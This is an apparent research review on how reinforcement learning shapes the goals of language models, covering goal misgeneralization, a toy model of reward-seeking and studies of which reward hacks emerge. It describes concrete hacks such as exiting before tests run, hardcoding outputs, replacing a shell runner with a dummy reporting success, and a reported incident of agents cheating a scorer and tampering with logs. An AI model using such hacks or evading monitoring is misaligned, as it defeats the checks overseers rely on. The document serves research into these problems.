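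According to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), AlphaProof trained on millions of problems it had formulated itself, and the Olympiad result took several days of computation. Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* reports that, for difficult problems, AlphaProof also generates many related variants and applies RL to them before returning to the original. Success on a variant earns a reward even if no attempt at the original has succeeded. Any progress on the original then comes through the model weights shared across the problems, as in an ordinary curriculum.

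*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies RL to individual open problems in science and engineering, so the policy need not generalize beyond the problem it is trained on. The paper reports new best results on almost all the problems it attempted, using an open model. Its method did better than an earlier one, ThetaEvolve, with the same model and compute budget.

Many open problems of this kind have graded scores, such as how tightly a program packs circles into a given space, so the model can learn from small improvements long before it sets a record. But improving the program with the highest current score may not lead to the best solution. *CURIO* (2026) found that adding a curiosity signal to the task reward produced more varied programs than task reward alone on circle packing and a problem named after the mathematician Paul Erdős.

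A solution or a new record does not show how often the starting model would have succeeded. Given enough samples, that model might have matched even a record that beats all human attempts.

### Does the hard case ever last?

Someone might reply that improbable success is therefore a temporary problem. On this view, developers will not spend a large budget on RL that never earns a reward, so they will first raise p(S) with demonstrations, hints or easier tasks. The nearest-policy rule will then apply as usual.

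The published starting rates give this reply some support:

| Work | Success before RL |
|---|---|
| *POPE* | No passes in 128 attempts during selection, but 0.57% when measured again |
| Agrawal and colleagues, 7B model | No passes in 64 attempts during selection, but 0.7% when measured again |
| *What Outcome RL Buys*, hard training problems | 5.6% of problems solved within eight attempts |
| Zhang and colleagues, hardest problems | Near zero within 128 attempts |

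Success may have been negligible only in the last row, where RL worked best on easier problems that the model could sometimes solve. So in these experiments, ordinary sampling or an easier task provided the successes that training needed.

On this reply, however, the relative probabilities under the original model may no longer determine the result. In the earlier case, the hack had a probability of 10^−5 and the honest solution 10^−9. If training with hints raises the honest rate to one in 1,000 and leaves the hack rate alone, about 99% of successes will be honest, whereas almost none would be under the original proportions. Hints that happened to make the hack easier would have the opposite effect.

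Developers also cannot always choose which kind of success they make more likely. If no human has solved a problem, nobody can supply a demonstration or the start of a known solution. Developers can still use search, self-generated variants and partial scores, but these make whatever the checker accepts more likely. Lean accepts only valid proofs of the formal statement, while most software tests also accept some programs that do not do what the test designers intended.

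If the demonstrations, hints or search stop before the main RL stage, developers can at least make a new prediction by sampling from the model that enters that stage. If it succeeds 1% of the time, 10,000 rollouts will contain about 100 successes, enough to estimate how often it uses each common method. If hints or search continue throughout RL, the source of the successes keeps changing, so counting methods at the start will be a less reliable way to predict the outcome.

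## How network architecture and generalization affect which goals are learned

Hints and easier tasks help with a hard problem only because a network applies what it learns on one prompt to others. An update on one rollout also changes the probabilities of other rollouts for the same prompt, including ones that training has never sampled, so an improbable success can become much more likely before it receives any reward. The base model's probabilities alone don't determine which successes become more likely this way.

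### Updates to outputs that nobody sampled

Suppose a policy gradient step of size η reinforces a rollout y with advantage A. To a first approximation, the log-probability of any other rollout y′ changes by

Δ ln π(y′) ≈ η · A · ( ∇θ ln π(y) · ∇θ ln π(y′) )

The expression in brackets is the dot product of two gradients. It is positive if the weight changes that make y more likely also make y′ more likely, and negative if they make y′ less likely.

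A softmax policy stored as a table, with a separate logit for each output, has almost no room to generalize. When training samples an output y with advantage A, a policy-gradient step with learning rate η changes ln(π_a/π_b) by η · A · (π_b − π_a) for any two other outputs a and b. If their probabilities are 10^−9 and 10^−12, the change is about a billionth of η · A in size, so their ratio stays practically fixed until training samples one of them.

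In a network, training on other problems can greatly change the ratio between the probabilities of two solutions, even if training has sampled neither. Suppose a hack has a probability of 10^−9 and an honest solution 10^−12. Each training step on other problems adds 0.005 nats to the log-probability of the hack and 0.015 to that of the honest solution. After 1,000 steps, the hack has a probability of 1.5 × 10^−7 and the honest solution 3.3 × 10^−6, so the honest solution is 22 times more likely than the hack. If the two increases were swapped, the hack would be 22 million times more likely than the honest solution.

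The dot product depends on how the network represents the two rollouts, and p does not determine it. Two networks could assign the same probability to every output and receive the same update on the same rollout, yet end up with different probabilities for the other outputs.

Behaviour learned in RL transfers to new prompts, as it did in the experiments with puzzles and string functions. The nearest-policy rule would not predict this for a lookup table, which stores its behaviour on each prompt separately. The KL divergence averages over prompts, so the table that minimizes it would keep the base model's behaviour on every prompt outside the training set. Limiting the rule to policies that a network can represent would allow for transfer, but the prediction would then depend on the network as well as on p.

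### Goals as behaviour in new situations

A policy's *goal*, in the behavioural sense, is what it pursues when its situation changes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended objective, which the training reward expresses, from the behavioural objective, which the agent appears to optimize. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it pursues something other than the intended objective.

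They distinguish this from plain incompetence by comparing two explanations of the agent's behaviour: a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward function, and a mixture of arbitrary policies with no particular aim. The agent counts as goal-directed if its behaviour is more probable under the mixture of agents. This definition doesn't require the agent to represent its goal internally, and several goals may fit the same behaviour until someone finds a situation where they would lead to different behaviour.

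Suppose a model trains only on coding tasks where the grader rewards what the user wants. One policy it could learn does what the user asks, and another does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two policies can write the same programs, earn the same reward and have the same KL divergence from the base model on every training prompt.

A prompt in which the user's request conflicts with the grader's criteria would distinguish a model that aims to follow the user from one that aims to satisfy the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a model late in its RL training for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

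### Coins, walls and colours

The classic experiments on goal misgeneralization used small agents that learned video games from random weights. Because these agents had no pretraining, they are a poor guide to how often language models will misgeneralize, but they let researchers see the effect of a network and its training data without a learned prior.

In CoinRun, an agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Seeking the coin and running right produce the same rollouts on the training levels, so even an exact calculation of p(·|S) cannot distinguish between the two goals.

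Goal generalization improved greatly when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to seek the coin after continuing to train on the changed levels without any reward information from them. Because that agent had already seen the new situations, the result does not compare the algorithms under the same conditions.

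Varied training does not always solve the problem. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner. It still used location as a proxy when training placed the cheese anywhere in a fairly large region around the corner. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

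*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues that the training objective is partly responsible. If the intended goal and a wrong goal can be told apart in only one level in 10,000, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01% of the maximum expected reward, so approximate training may never correct it. Minimax regret training instead minimizes the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible result on any level, however rare that level is. The paper proves that approximately optimizing this objective rules out goal misgeneralization under its definition. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary randomized training, though they did not always find the minimax regret policy.

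### The effect of the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze.

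In tests with a red line and a yellow gem, most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the gem. When the line was green instead, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the mazes it saw.

The explanation is that the agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and the green channel, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on green tends to go for a green line, and one that relies on red tends to go for the yellow gem. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between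 those lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, so the colour channel accounts for much but not all of the effect.

They then trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three channels. One of the 512 navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.005% to 1.1%. They also searched for outliers across 11 pairs of objects with several methods, so they could be expected to find some unusual agents. The variation between ordinary agents is stronger evidence that the seed can determine which goal an agent learns.

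This randomness differs from the luck of finding a particular success first, because every agent here could reach the yellow line and the reward didn't distinguish between the ways of recognizing it. Pooling many runs would show how often each goal emerges, but p(·|S) on the training mazes would not predict those frequencies.

### How an earlier goal persists

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. They trained 298 agents in mazes to reach either one object, such as a red cross, or two different objects in successive stages. In some runs, the mazes also contained a distractor that earned no reward. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

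The preferences were fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, similar to a chess rating, and the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what the yellow-line experiments had suggested. Both groups used convolutional networks, so the type of network alone does not determine which feature matters more. The images, mazes and training details differed between the two groups' experiments.

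Their explanation is a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Let φ list the features of the training object and φ′ those of another object. If all values start at zero and training stops when the training object reaches value V, the other object ends up with the value

V · ( φ′ · SSᵀφ ) / ( φ · SSᵀφ )

The matrix S describes how quickly the network learns to value each feature and how much learning about one spills over to another. Suppose there is no spillover and S gives shape a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 1. Training on a red cross then gives a blue cross 80% of V and a red diamond 20%. If V is 5, the agent picks the blue cross over the red diamond about 95% of the time. With the weights reversed, it picks the red diamond equally often. The two agents learn different goals even though they start with the same preferences and get the same reward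 for the same object.

The model also predicts that old goals persist. Suppose every feature has equal weight, and training on a red cross gives V/2 to red and V/2 to the cross shape. In the second stage, only a red diamond earns reward. It already has a value of V/2 because it is red, so training adds only another V/2, split equally between red and the diamond shape. The diamond shape ends up with V/4, while the cross shape still has V/2. Given a choice between a blue cross and a blue diamond, the agent will therefore tend to choose the cross, even though it was most recently trained to find diamonds. An agent trained only on the red diamond would choose the blue diamond.

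The trained agents followed this pattern. Features from the first stage kept some of their value, and a feature that appeared in both stages limited how much value a new one gained. In these mazes, the final reward and the starting network therefore did not fully determine the goal. The training path also affected it, which the experiments on warm-ups with language models could not establish.

However, the order of the training stages seems to matter less than the full set of training objects. A version of the model that ignored order predicted preferences almost as well, while a version that considered only the last stage did worse. Brown and Young used a single seed for each agent. Given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's findings, some differences between individual agents may come from their seeds, although patterns across many agents are harder to explain by seeds.

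### A toy model of reward-seeking

Reasoning about how to earn reward could be useful on many tasks, while a trick for one kind of puzzle is useful only there. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, uses a mathematical model to ask when this breadth would make reward-seeking win. It assumes that each rollout is either reward-seeking or not. In environment i, the expected reward is

J_i = z_i · x_i + (1 − z_i) · y_i

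Here z_i is the *propensity*, the probability that a rollout is reward-seeking. The *reward-seeking skill* x_i is the expected reward of such a rollout, and the *local skill* y_i is the expected reward of any other rollout.

Training changes all three through their log-odds, ln(z/(1 − z)) and so on. Each has a *learnability* α, which sets how fast it improves, and a *transfer* coefficient C_ij, which sets how much training in environment j affects environment i. Gradient ascent with these ingredients can be written as

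d logit(z_i)/dt = α_z · Σ_j C^z_ij · z_j(1 − z_j)(x_j − y_j)

d logit(x_i)/dt = α_x · Σ_j C^x_ij · z_j · x_j(1 − x_j)

d logit(y_i)/dt = α_y · Σ_j C^y_ij · (1 − z_j) · y_j(1 − y_j)

where logit means log-odds. The first equation makes reward-seeking more common as long as it earns more than the alternative. The other two make each skill improve faster the more rollouts use it.

Suppose reward-seeking is rare at first but earns more reward when it occurs. Training begins to make it more common, but the model still practises the local skill in nearly all rollouts. If the local skill comes to earn as much reward before reward-seeking becomes common, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stays rare.

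More environments can change the outcome. If a fraction c of the learning in each of N identical environments transfers to every other, the effective learnability is α · (1 + (N − 1)c). When the propensity for reward-seeking transfers well and local skills hardly transfer, adding environments speeds up reward-seeking but not its competitor. The post's main result is that reward-seeking needs more environments to win when its initial propensity is lower. The boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

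In the equations above, z grows at a rate of about A · z² · (x − y) while it is small, where A is the effective learnability of the propensity. Reward-seeking takes off only if A times the initial propensity exceeds a threshold that depends on the skills, so if the initial propensity is ten times lower, A must be ten times higher. The table gives a rough calculation with x = 0.5, y = 0.1, c = 0.1 for the propensity, no transfer of local skills and learnabilities of 1. It ignores any improvement in the reward-seeking skill during the race, which would lower the numbers.

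| Initial propensity for reward-seeking | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 270 |
| 0.1% | about 2,800 |
| 0.01% | about 28,000 |

So generalization can compensate for a low prior, but in this model the required A is inversely proportional to the initial propensity. This relationship depends on the optimizer. If the propensity followed the natural gradient instead, the required A would grow only with the logarithm of one over the initial propensity. Both versions use exact averages, so they leave out the wait for the first reward-seeking rollout, which would be decisive at a propensity of 10^−9.

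### Objections to the model

The post itself calls several of its assumptions unrealistic:

- Every rollout is either reward-seeking or not, and a single number describes the tendency in each environment.
- Both skills can eventually earn full reward.
- Getting better at the task without thinking about reward does not help when the model does think about reward.
- Transfers from different environments simply add up.
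- Training uses all environments in parallel.

Reward-seeking would be more likely to win if the third assumption were relaxed so that local skill also helped reward-seeking rollouts. The post also reports simulations in which environments differ and transfer between them depends on their similarity. The pattern was the same when reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

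The argument depends mostly on those two conditions, and commenters questioned both. One suggested that context-specific drives might make the best strategies easier to notice and learn, in which case reward-seeking would have no advantage. Another wanted the model to include the difficulty of learning a skill. If reward-seeking only adds to local skill in each environment, developing it separately may not be worth the effort. But if one general skill replaces many local ones, it could become dominant from almost any starting propensity.

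Another objection is that transfer does not distinguish reward-seeking from other general skills. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely. Varied training may therefore favour careful reasoning, checking one's work or following the user's intentions, none of which requires thinking about the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks, so dividing rollouts into two groups may put quite different goals in the same group.

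In the comments, the post's writer explained that "reward-seeking" means only that a model thinks about the grading process, rather than taking high-reward actions without thinking about it, and that a reward-seeker in this sense could behave well or badly in new situations. A commenter objected that this definition conflates whether the model plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence.

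According to the post, nobody has yet validated the model empirically. The post proposes fine-tuning language models to have a known propensity and skill gap, running RL on different numbers of environments, and checking whether the predicted boundary appears. Without these results, the transfer coefficients are guesses. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that exploits learned in RL transferred to other tasks in "structured but limited ways", which suggests that a single coefficient is too simple.

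### Measuring reward-seeking in a language model

There is some evidence that reward-seeking grows during real training. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In the first set, graders reward a coding style that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, opposes. In the second, the preferences are reversed. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy uses that style than the second. It is positive if the model follows graders and negative if it ignores them and follows the other authority.

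In an RL run of OpenAI's o3 model that did not include safety training, the grader gap tended to rise from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small. In one later test, where the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise, the late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

This is better evidence than a model's written reasoning, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. But the documents had to teach the model what graders want, so the results could partly reflect how readily each checkpoint learns from them. The comparison with other authorities makes that less likely. The experiment followed one training run and did not vary the number of environments, so it doesn't test the main prediction of *Physics of RL*.

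### Does the architecture replace the prior?

When p(·|S) does not distinguish between two goals, which one a pretrained model learns depends on its pretraining as well as its architecture. Pretraining sets the weights, and the dot product that determines how an update generalizes depends on both the current weights and the architecture. Much of what looks like an inductive bias of the network is therefore learned. For example, a model pretrained on a lot of text about graders and test suites may have features that link one attempt to please a grader with another, which the same architecture with random weights would lack.

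The Countdown experiments by Gandhi and colleagues fit this view, since fine-tuning Llama on habits of reasoning was enough for it to match Qwen after RL, despite any differences in design. But both models are transformers, so the experiments provide little evidence about networks that differ more.

The base model's odds could also matter in a way that its successful rollouts do not reveal. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* treats a policy as a mixture of motivations, each with its own behaviour:

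π(a) = Σ_m π(m) · π(a | m)

In Geodesic's example, an aligned and a misaligned motivation produce the same actions in training but different ones elsewhere. A softmax table gives each motivation's probability, so the one that starts out more common takes over, as with any two equally rewarded outputs. Runs that start with different proportions of the two therefore behave differently only in new situations. Geodesic stresses that the example proves nothing about language models, which may not contain separate motivations.

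If something like this happens in language models, counting successful methods on the training prompts won't detect it. Also sampling the base model on prompts where the candidate goals lead to different actions would improve the forecast. If 95% of the responses to these prompts favor the user, that is some evidence about RL's starting point, even though every training prompt rewards both goals equally. Transfer during training could still change the proportion.

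To separate the effect of architecture from that of learned bias, researchers could pretrain two kinds of network on the same text until they performed equally well. They would then check that both succeeded at the RL tasks equally often and by the same methods, and give both the same updates on the same rollouts. If their goals differed consistently afterwards across many seeds, the difference would come from something that p on the training tasks does not capture. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison. The maze studies each used one kind of network, and comparisons between Qwen and Llama change the pretraining data as well as the model. The proposed experiment would also need a condition in which the same architecture learns from different text, to estimate how much of the difference pretraining alone can produce.

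## Which reward hacks appear

Where the intended solution is very rare, most of the reward in a training run will come from hacks, and there are usually several to choose from. The model might learn the hack that was likeliest under the base model, the one it happened to find first, or the one that earlier training had made easy. Repeated runs could separate these predictions:

| What determines the hack | Runs that differ only in the random seed | Runs with different earlier training |
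|---|---|---|
| Base probability | Nearly all learn the same hack | The original model's likeliest hack still wins |
| First discovery | Different runs learn different hacks, in proportion to how often each hack occurs | The proportions change if the starting frequencies do |
| Earlier training | Nearly all learn the same hack | The winning hack changes |

### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, ran something close to this test. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. The only reward came from a judge, another language model that compared each answer with the correct one. Judges like this sometimes accept junk answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

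For 14 kinds of junk answer, Lyu and colleagues measured in advance how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the number of responses per training step gives the hack's *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded responses per step. With 256 responses per step, a string that appears in 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3. Ranking hacks by exposure is therefore the same as ranking them by their share of the base model's successes.

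A hack took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the hack with the highest exposure took hold first. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first hack in six of these runs, and the hack's frequency under the model alone did so in two. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues chose pairs of hacks for which exposure disagreed with one of the two simpler measures, and exposure made the correct prediction in all six. They also repeated four runs with a rule blocking one hack, and predictions recorded beforehand were correct about which hack would take hold first in three of them.

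This is good evidence for the base-probability prediction, although the hacks were not naturally this common. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model were junk of any of the 14 kinds. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with junk. Without this fine-tuning, no hack took hold within 300 steps. Even if the judge had accepted all the natural junk, the model would have earned only about one reward for it every 36 steps. At that rate, it would have needed more than 8,000 steps to collect 234 rewards, the fewest that any hack in the main runs earned before taking hold.

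The fine-tuning is a form of earlier training, and it influenced the result by changing how common each hack was when RL began. In the core runs, a hack took hold in none of the 112 cases where it made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, and in seven of the 112 where it made up 4%. So the predictions about base probability and earlier training agree here, if "base model" means the model that enters RL.

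The luck of which hack was found first mattered little, because each winning hack was rewarded from the first few steps. In the main runs, winning hacks were rewarded 234 to 804 times before they took hold. If a hack grows from 2% to 7% of responses over 400 rewards, each reward raises its frequency by only about 0.3% of its current value on average. At that rate, a single early success does not decide the outcome, and the more common hack should nearly always win, as in the earlier simulation of first successes. The order of discovery could still matter for a hack that appears once in millions of rollouts.

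Hacks took hold only on hard problems, which the original model solved in about 17% of attempts. On easy problems, which it solved 76% of the time, none did, even with exposures as high as 9.4. GRPO explains at least part of this. In a group of eight where a fraction q of the responses pass, a passing response has an advantage of

√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

This is about 1.9 if 20% pass and 0.7 if 64% pass, so an accepted hack gets a much larger boost where honest answers rarely succeed. The two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources. Lyu and colleagues did not test problems that the model almost never solves, but the formula suggests that hacks would have even less competition from honest answers there.

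### Hacks that take over later

The first hack to spread was sometimes replaced by one that passed more often. In four of the paired runs, the first hack to spread was more common at the start than the other hack but had a lower acceptance rate (61% against 90% in two runs, and 69% against 86% in the other two). In three of these four runs, the other hack had replaced it by step 300. Once the first hack makes up most of a group, the average reward rises to that hack's acceptance rate, and only something that passes more often can still become more common.

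The fourth run instead ended with the worse hack, because the better one had disappeared from the model's responses before it could take over. A run can therefore lose a more rewarding hack in the same way that it can lose a more capable honest method.

The nearest-policy rule compares policies that always pass, so these takeovers don't contradict it. Neither hack passed on every problem, so the two earned different rewards. Exposure predicts which hack emerges first, but acceptance matters more later, as long as the model still samples the alternatives.

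Something similar happened in the coding experiments in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026). In one environment, the prompt shows a few example tests, and a program earns full reward for passing either those or the full test suite. At first, the programs that passed only the examples were mostly honest attempts with mistakes. Clear hardcoding of the expected outputs was much rarer, but it came to dominate. A plausible reason is that a flawed algorithm passes the examples only when its mistakes happen not to affect them, whereas hardcoding works on nearly any problem, so a model that learns it on one problem can use it on others.

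Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs with two small Qwen3 models and tried to predict the *onset* of hacking, the point at which it reaches half of all rollouts. A higher hacking rate before RL did not always mean an earlier onset, and runs from the same starting model could reach onset at very different times. Using more rollouts per prompt led to an earlier onset, probably because rare hacks appeared sooner. Putting easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. This may be because the hard problems then come together late in training, when honest solutions compete little with hacks.

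The simulator SimHack tracks the chance of a correct answer, a hack or anything else on each prompt. It learns from a few real runs how reinforcing one behaviour on one prompt affects the others. For new training recipes, its prediction of the median onset of hacking was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. Four orderings chosen with the simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orderings.

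The starting rate did not predict onset, but this is compatible with the success of exposure as a predictor. Lyu and colleagues compared hacks within a run, where all of them face the same learning rate and problems, whereas Deng and colleagues compared runs in which these differ. The base model's probabilities may therefore predict which hack comes first better than they predict when it comes.

### When a hack is hard to find

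Hacks can also be too rare for RL to discover. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers tried to elicit them with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, but RL produced less hacking than they expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalize hacking from one coding problem to another. In supervised fine-tuning experiments, the GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily. Deng and colleagues easily produced hacks in Qwen 3 models, but each of their environments had one loophole that applied to every problem.

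A small amount of exposure to a hack before RL can change this. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed built on the Countdown arithmetic game, gives the model one file for its solution and another containing the test. It counts a rollout as a hack if the test passes but the arithmetic is wrong. Lyu and colleagues found that hacking examples making up about 1% of the fine-tuning data were enough for the behaviour to resurface during RL. Developers who fine-tune on another model's solutions could unknowingly introduce a hack this way.

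A hack's probability is hard to measure before the hack appears. In another project, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of a model to produce exploits, then used the copy's reasoning as an opening for the original model to continue. *Importance sampling* corrects for this opening by weighting each rollout according to how likely the original model was to produce it unaided. Early in training, this method underestimated exploit rates by orders of magnitude. It therefore cannot yet be used to distinguish a probability of 10^−6 from one of 10^−9, though it could still rank hacks correctly if the errors were similar for all of them.

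### The same hacks by different routes

A model can learn about a hack from documents, from its prompt or by its own exploration, and the route might affect what else it learns. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack the company's production coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. The researchers had told the models about the hacks, either through synthetic documents before RL or in the prompt.

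Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models, using two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. The models worked on competition programming problems. The three possible hacks were exiting before the tests ran, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and adding a configuration file that interferes with the tests.

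In the prompted version, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them at most settings. In the document version, the models trained on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts about the hacks. Both Olmo models learned to hack during RL, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When a configuration error combined the documents with the prompt, all four learned to hack.

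After training on the documents, the models mentioned the three hacks 25–30% of the time when asked general questions about reward hacking, up from 0–7%. Without a hint in the prompt, they still hacked very rarely before RL, though the original models never did in these tests. For Olmo, this small starting rate was enough for RL to amplify.

Golechha and colleagues then measured misalignment with tests adapted from Anthropic's, including tests of whether a model would disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague. The table shows the average misalignment rate across tests for the Olmo models in the prompted runs without a KL penalty.

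| Model | Hacks described in the prompt | Documents, seed 1 | Documents, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 12.8% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 6.3% | 5.7% |

The smaller model seems to have become more misaligned in the document runs than in the prompted runs, while the larger one shows no such difference. Most of the smaller model's score came from the test about framing a colleague, where one run reached 65%. The comparison is confounded because the document runs started from Olmo models without the usual post-training, while the prompted runs started from instruction-tuned ones. For Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the documents alone raised the misalignment score before any RL. A version of the 7B model trained with the hacks disabled also became slightly more misaligned.

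RL can also make models hack frequently without documents or hints. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b both learned to hack a varied set of coding environments through their own exploration, with a curriculum to help them find the first hacks. GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success. The models also hacked more in some new environments, mostly ones similar to those in training. But their scores on six tests of broader misalignment stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted monitoring both before and after training. Training with a prompt that called hacking evil didn't change this. Neither model was immune to broad misalignment, since supervised fine-tuning could produce it in both.

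| Experiment | Models | Source of the hacks | Environments | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Documents or prompt | Anthropic's production coding tasks | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Documents or prompt | Competition problems with three hacks | Inconsistent |
| RL without supplied hacks | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS | The models' own exploration | Varied coding tasks with many hacks | Close to none |

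It is tempting to conclude that supplying the hacks causes the wider misalignment. The three experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this, including:

- **The models' earlier training.** Claude, Olmo, GPT-OSS and Kimi had different post-training, which may have linked hacking to different kinds of character.
- **The hacks.** A model can memorize three tricks that always work, but many varied exploits might teach it a set of separate techniques.
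- **The RL settings.** The algorithms, KL penalties and lengths of training were not the same.
- **The measurements.** Golechha and colleagues rewrote the grading to remove false positives, such as gibberish marked as misaligned, and usually tested a checkpoint from just after hacking peaked.

Scale and realism may also matter. RL on 80 production environments with known loopholes led a model the size of Claude Opus to attempt unauthorized cyberattacks in simulations, tamper with its reward and try to evade monitoring. In tests, the model showed no evidence of seeking reward beyond the current episode or trying to preserve itself. Tampering also appears in much smaller settings. It was one of the four kinds of loophole in the games of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, where models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

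*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides better evidence about the route by comparing several kinds of reward hacker in one study. Some models had trained on synthetic documents, some had learned of the hacks from a prompt, and some had received *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt permits hacking so that it need not count as disobedience. The misalignment scores of the document-trained models differed from those of both other groups (p = 0.008 in each case). With four or five runs per group, that is the smallest p-value possible, so the document-trained models' scores did not overlap with those of either other group. Models that all hack can therefore differ in their wider behaviour depending on how they came to hack. But the documents could have caused some of the difference directly, as documents did for two of the models that Golechha and colleagues tested.

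Different test scores also don't necessarily mean different goals. OpenAI points out that a model might value a grader's approval for its own sake, or might seek it to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification. Both kinds of model would use the same hacks in training. Telling them apart would require situations where approval and the other objective conflict, and the misalignment tests above were not designed for that.

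### An incident outside the laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026), the agents developed a universal cheat for a cybersecurity test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

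Such an incident is compatible with all three predictions about which hack appears. The agents' behaviour might have been likely from the start, an early success might have reinforced it, or previous training might have made it easy. To distinguish these explanations, investigators would need to know how often earlier versions of the model behaved this way and which training runs rewarded it. METR has called for such root-cause investigations, and The Decoder reports that one question is whether specific RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

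### Does staying close to the base model prevent hacking?

A common argument is that modern RL makes bizarre strategies less likely, though still possible, because it changes the probabilities of actions only gradually. The game-playing agents of the 2010s often found absurd ways to score points, whereas a language model starts from human text. On this view, a model told to get someone out of a burning building should not learn to blow the building up, even if that would earn a high reward, unless it has already succeeded with similar strategies.

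The usual reply is that a KL penalty restrains wording much more than plans. Suppose a model that usually solves a problem honestly has a one-in-1,000 chance of writing "I could edit the tests instead", after which it writes ordinary code. If training makes it always choose to edit the tests, its KL divergence from the original model is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. With β = 0.02, the penalty is only 0.14, against a reward of 1. Writing 1,000 tokens of gibberish, each five nats less likely than normal text, would bring a penalty of 100, so the penalty keeps the text fluent but does little to stop the model from editing the tests.

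In the closed form for the optimal policy, setting β = 0.02 multiplies the base model's odds of success by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. If the only way to pass were a hack with a base probability of 10^−20, the optimal policy would still use it in 98% of rollouts. In practice, training would fail to reinforce this hack only because it would never sample it. As before, changing the strength of the penalty does not change the ratio of hacks to honest solutions.

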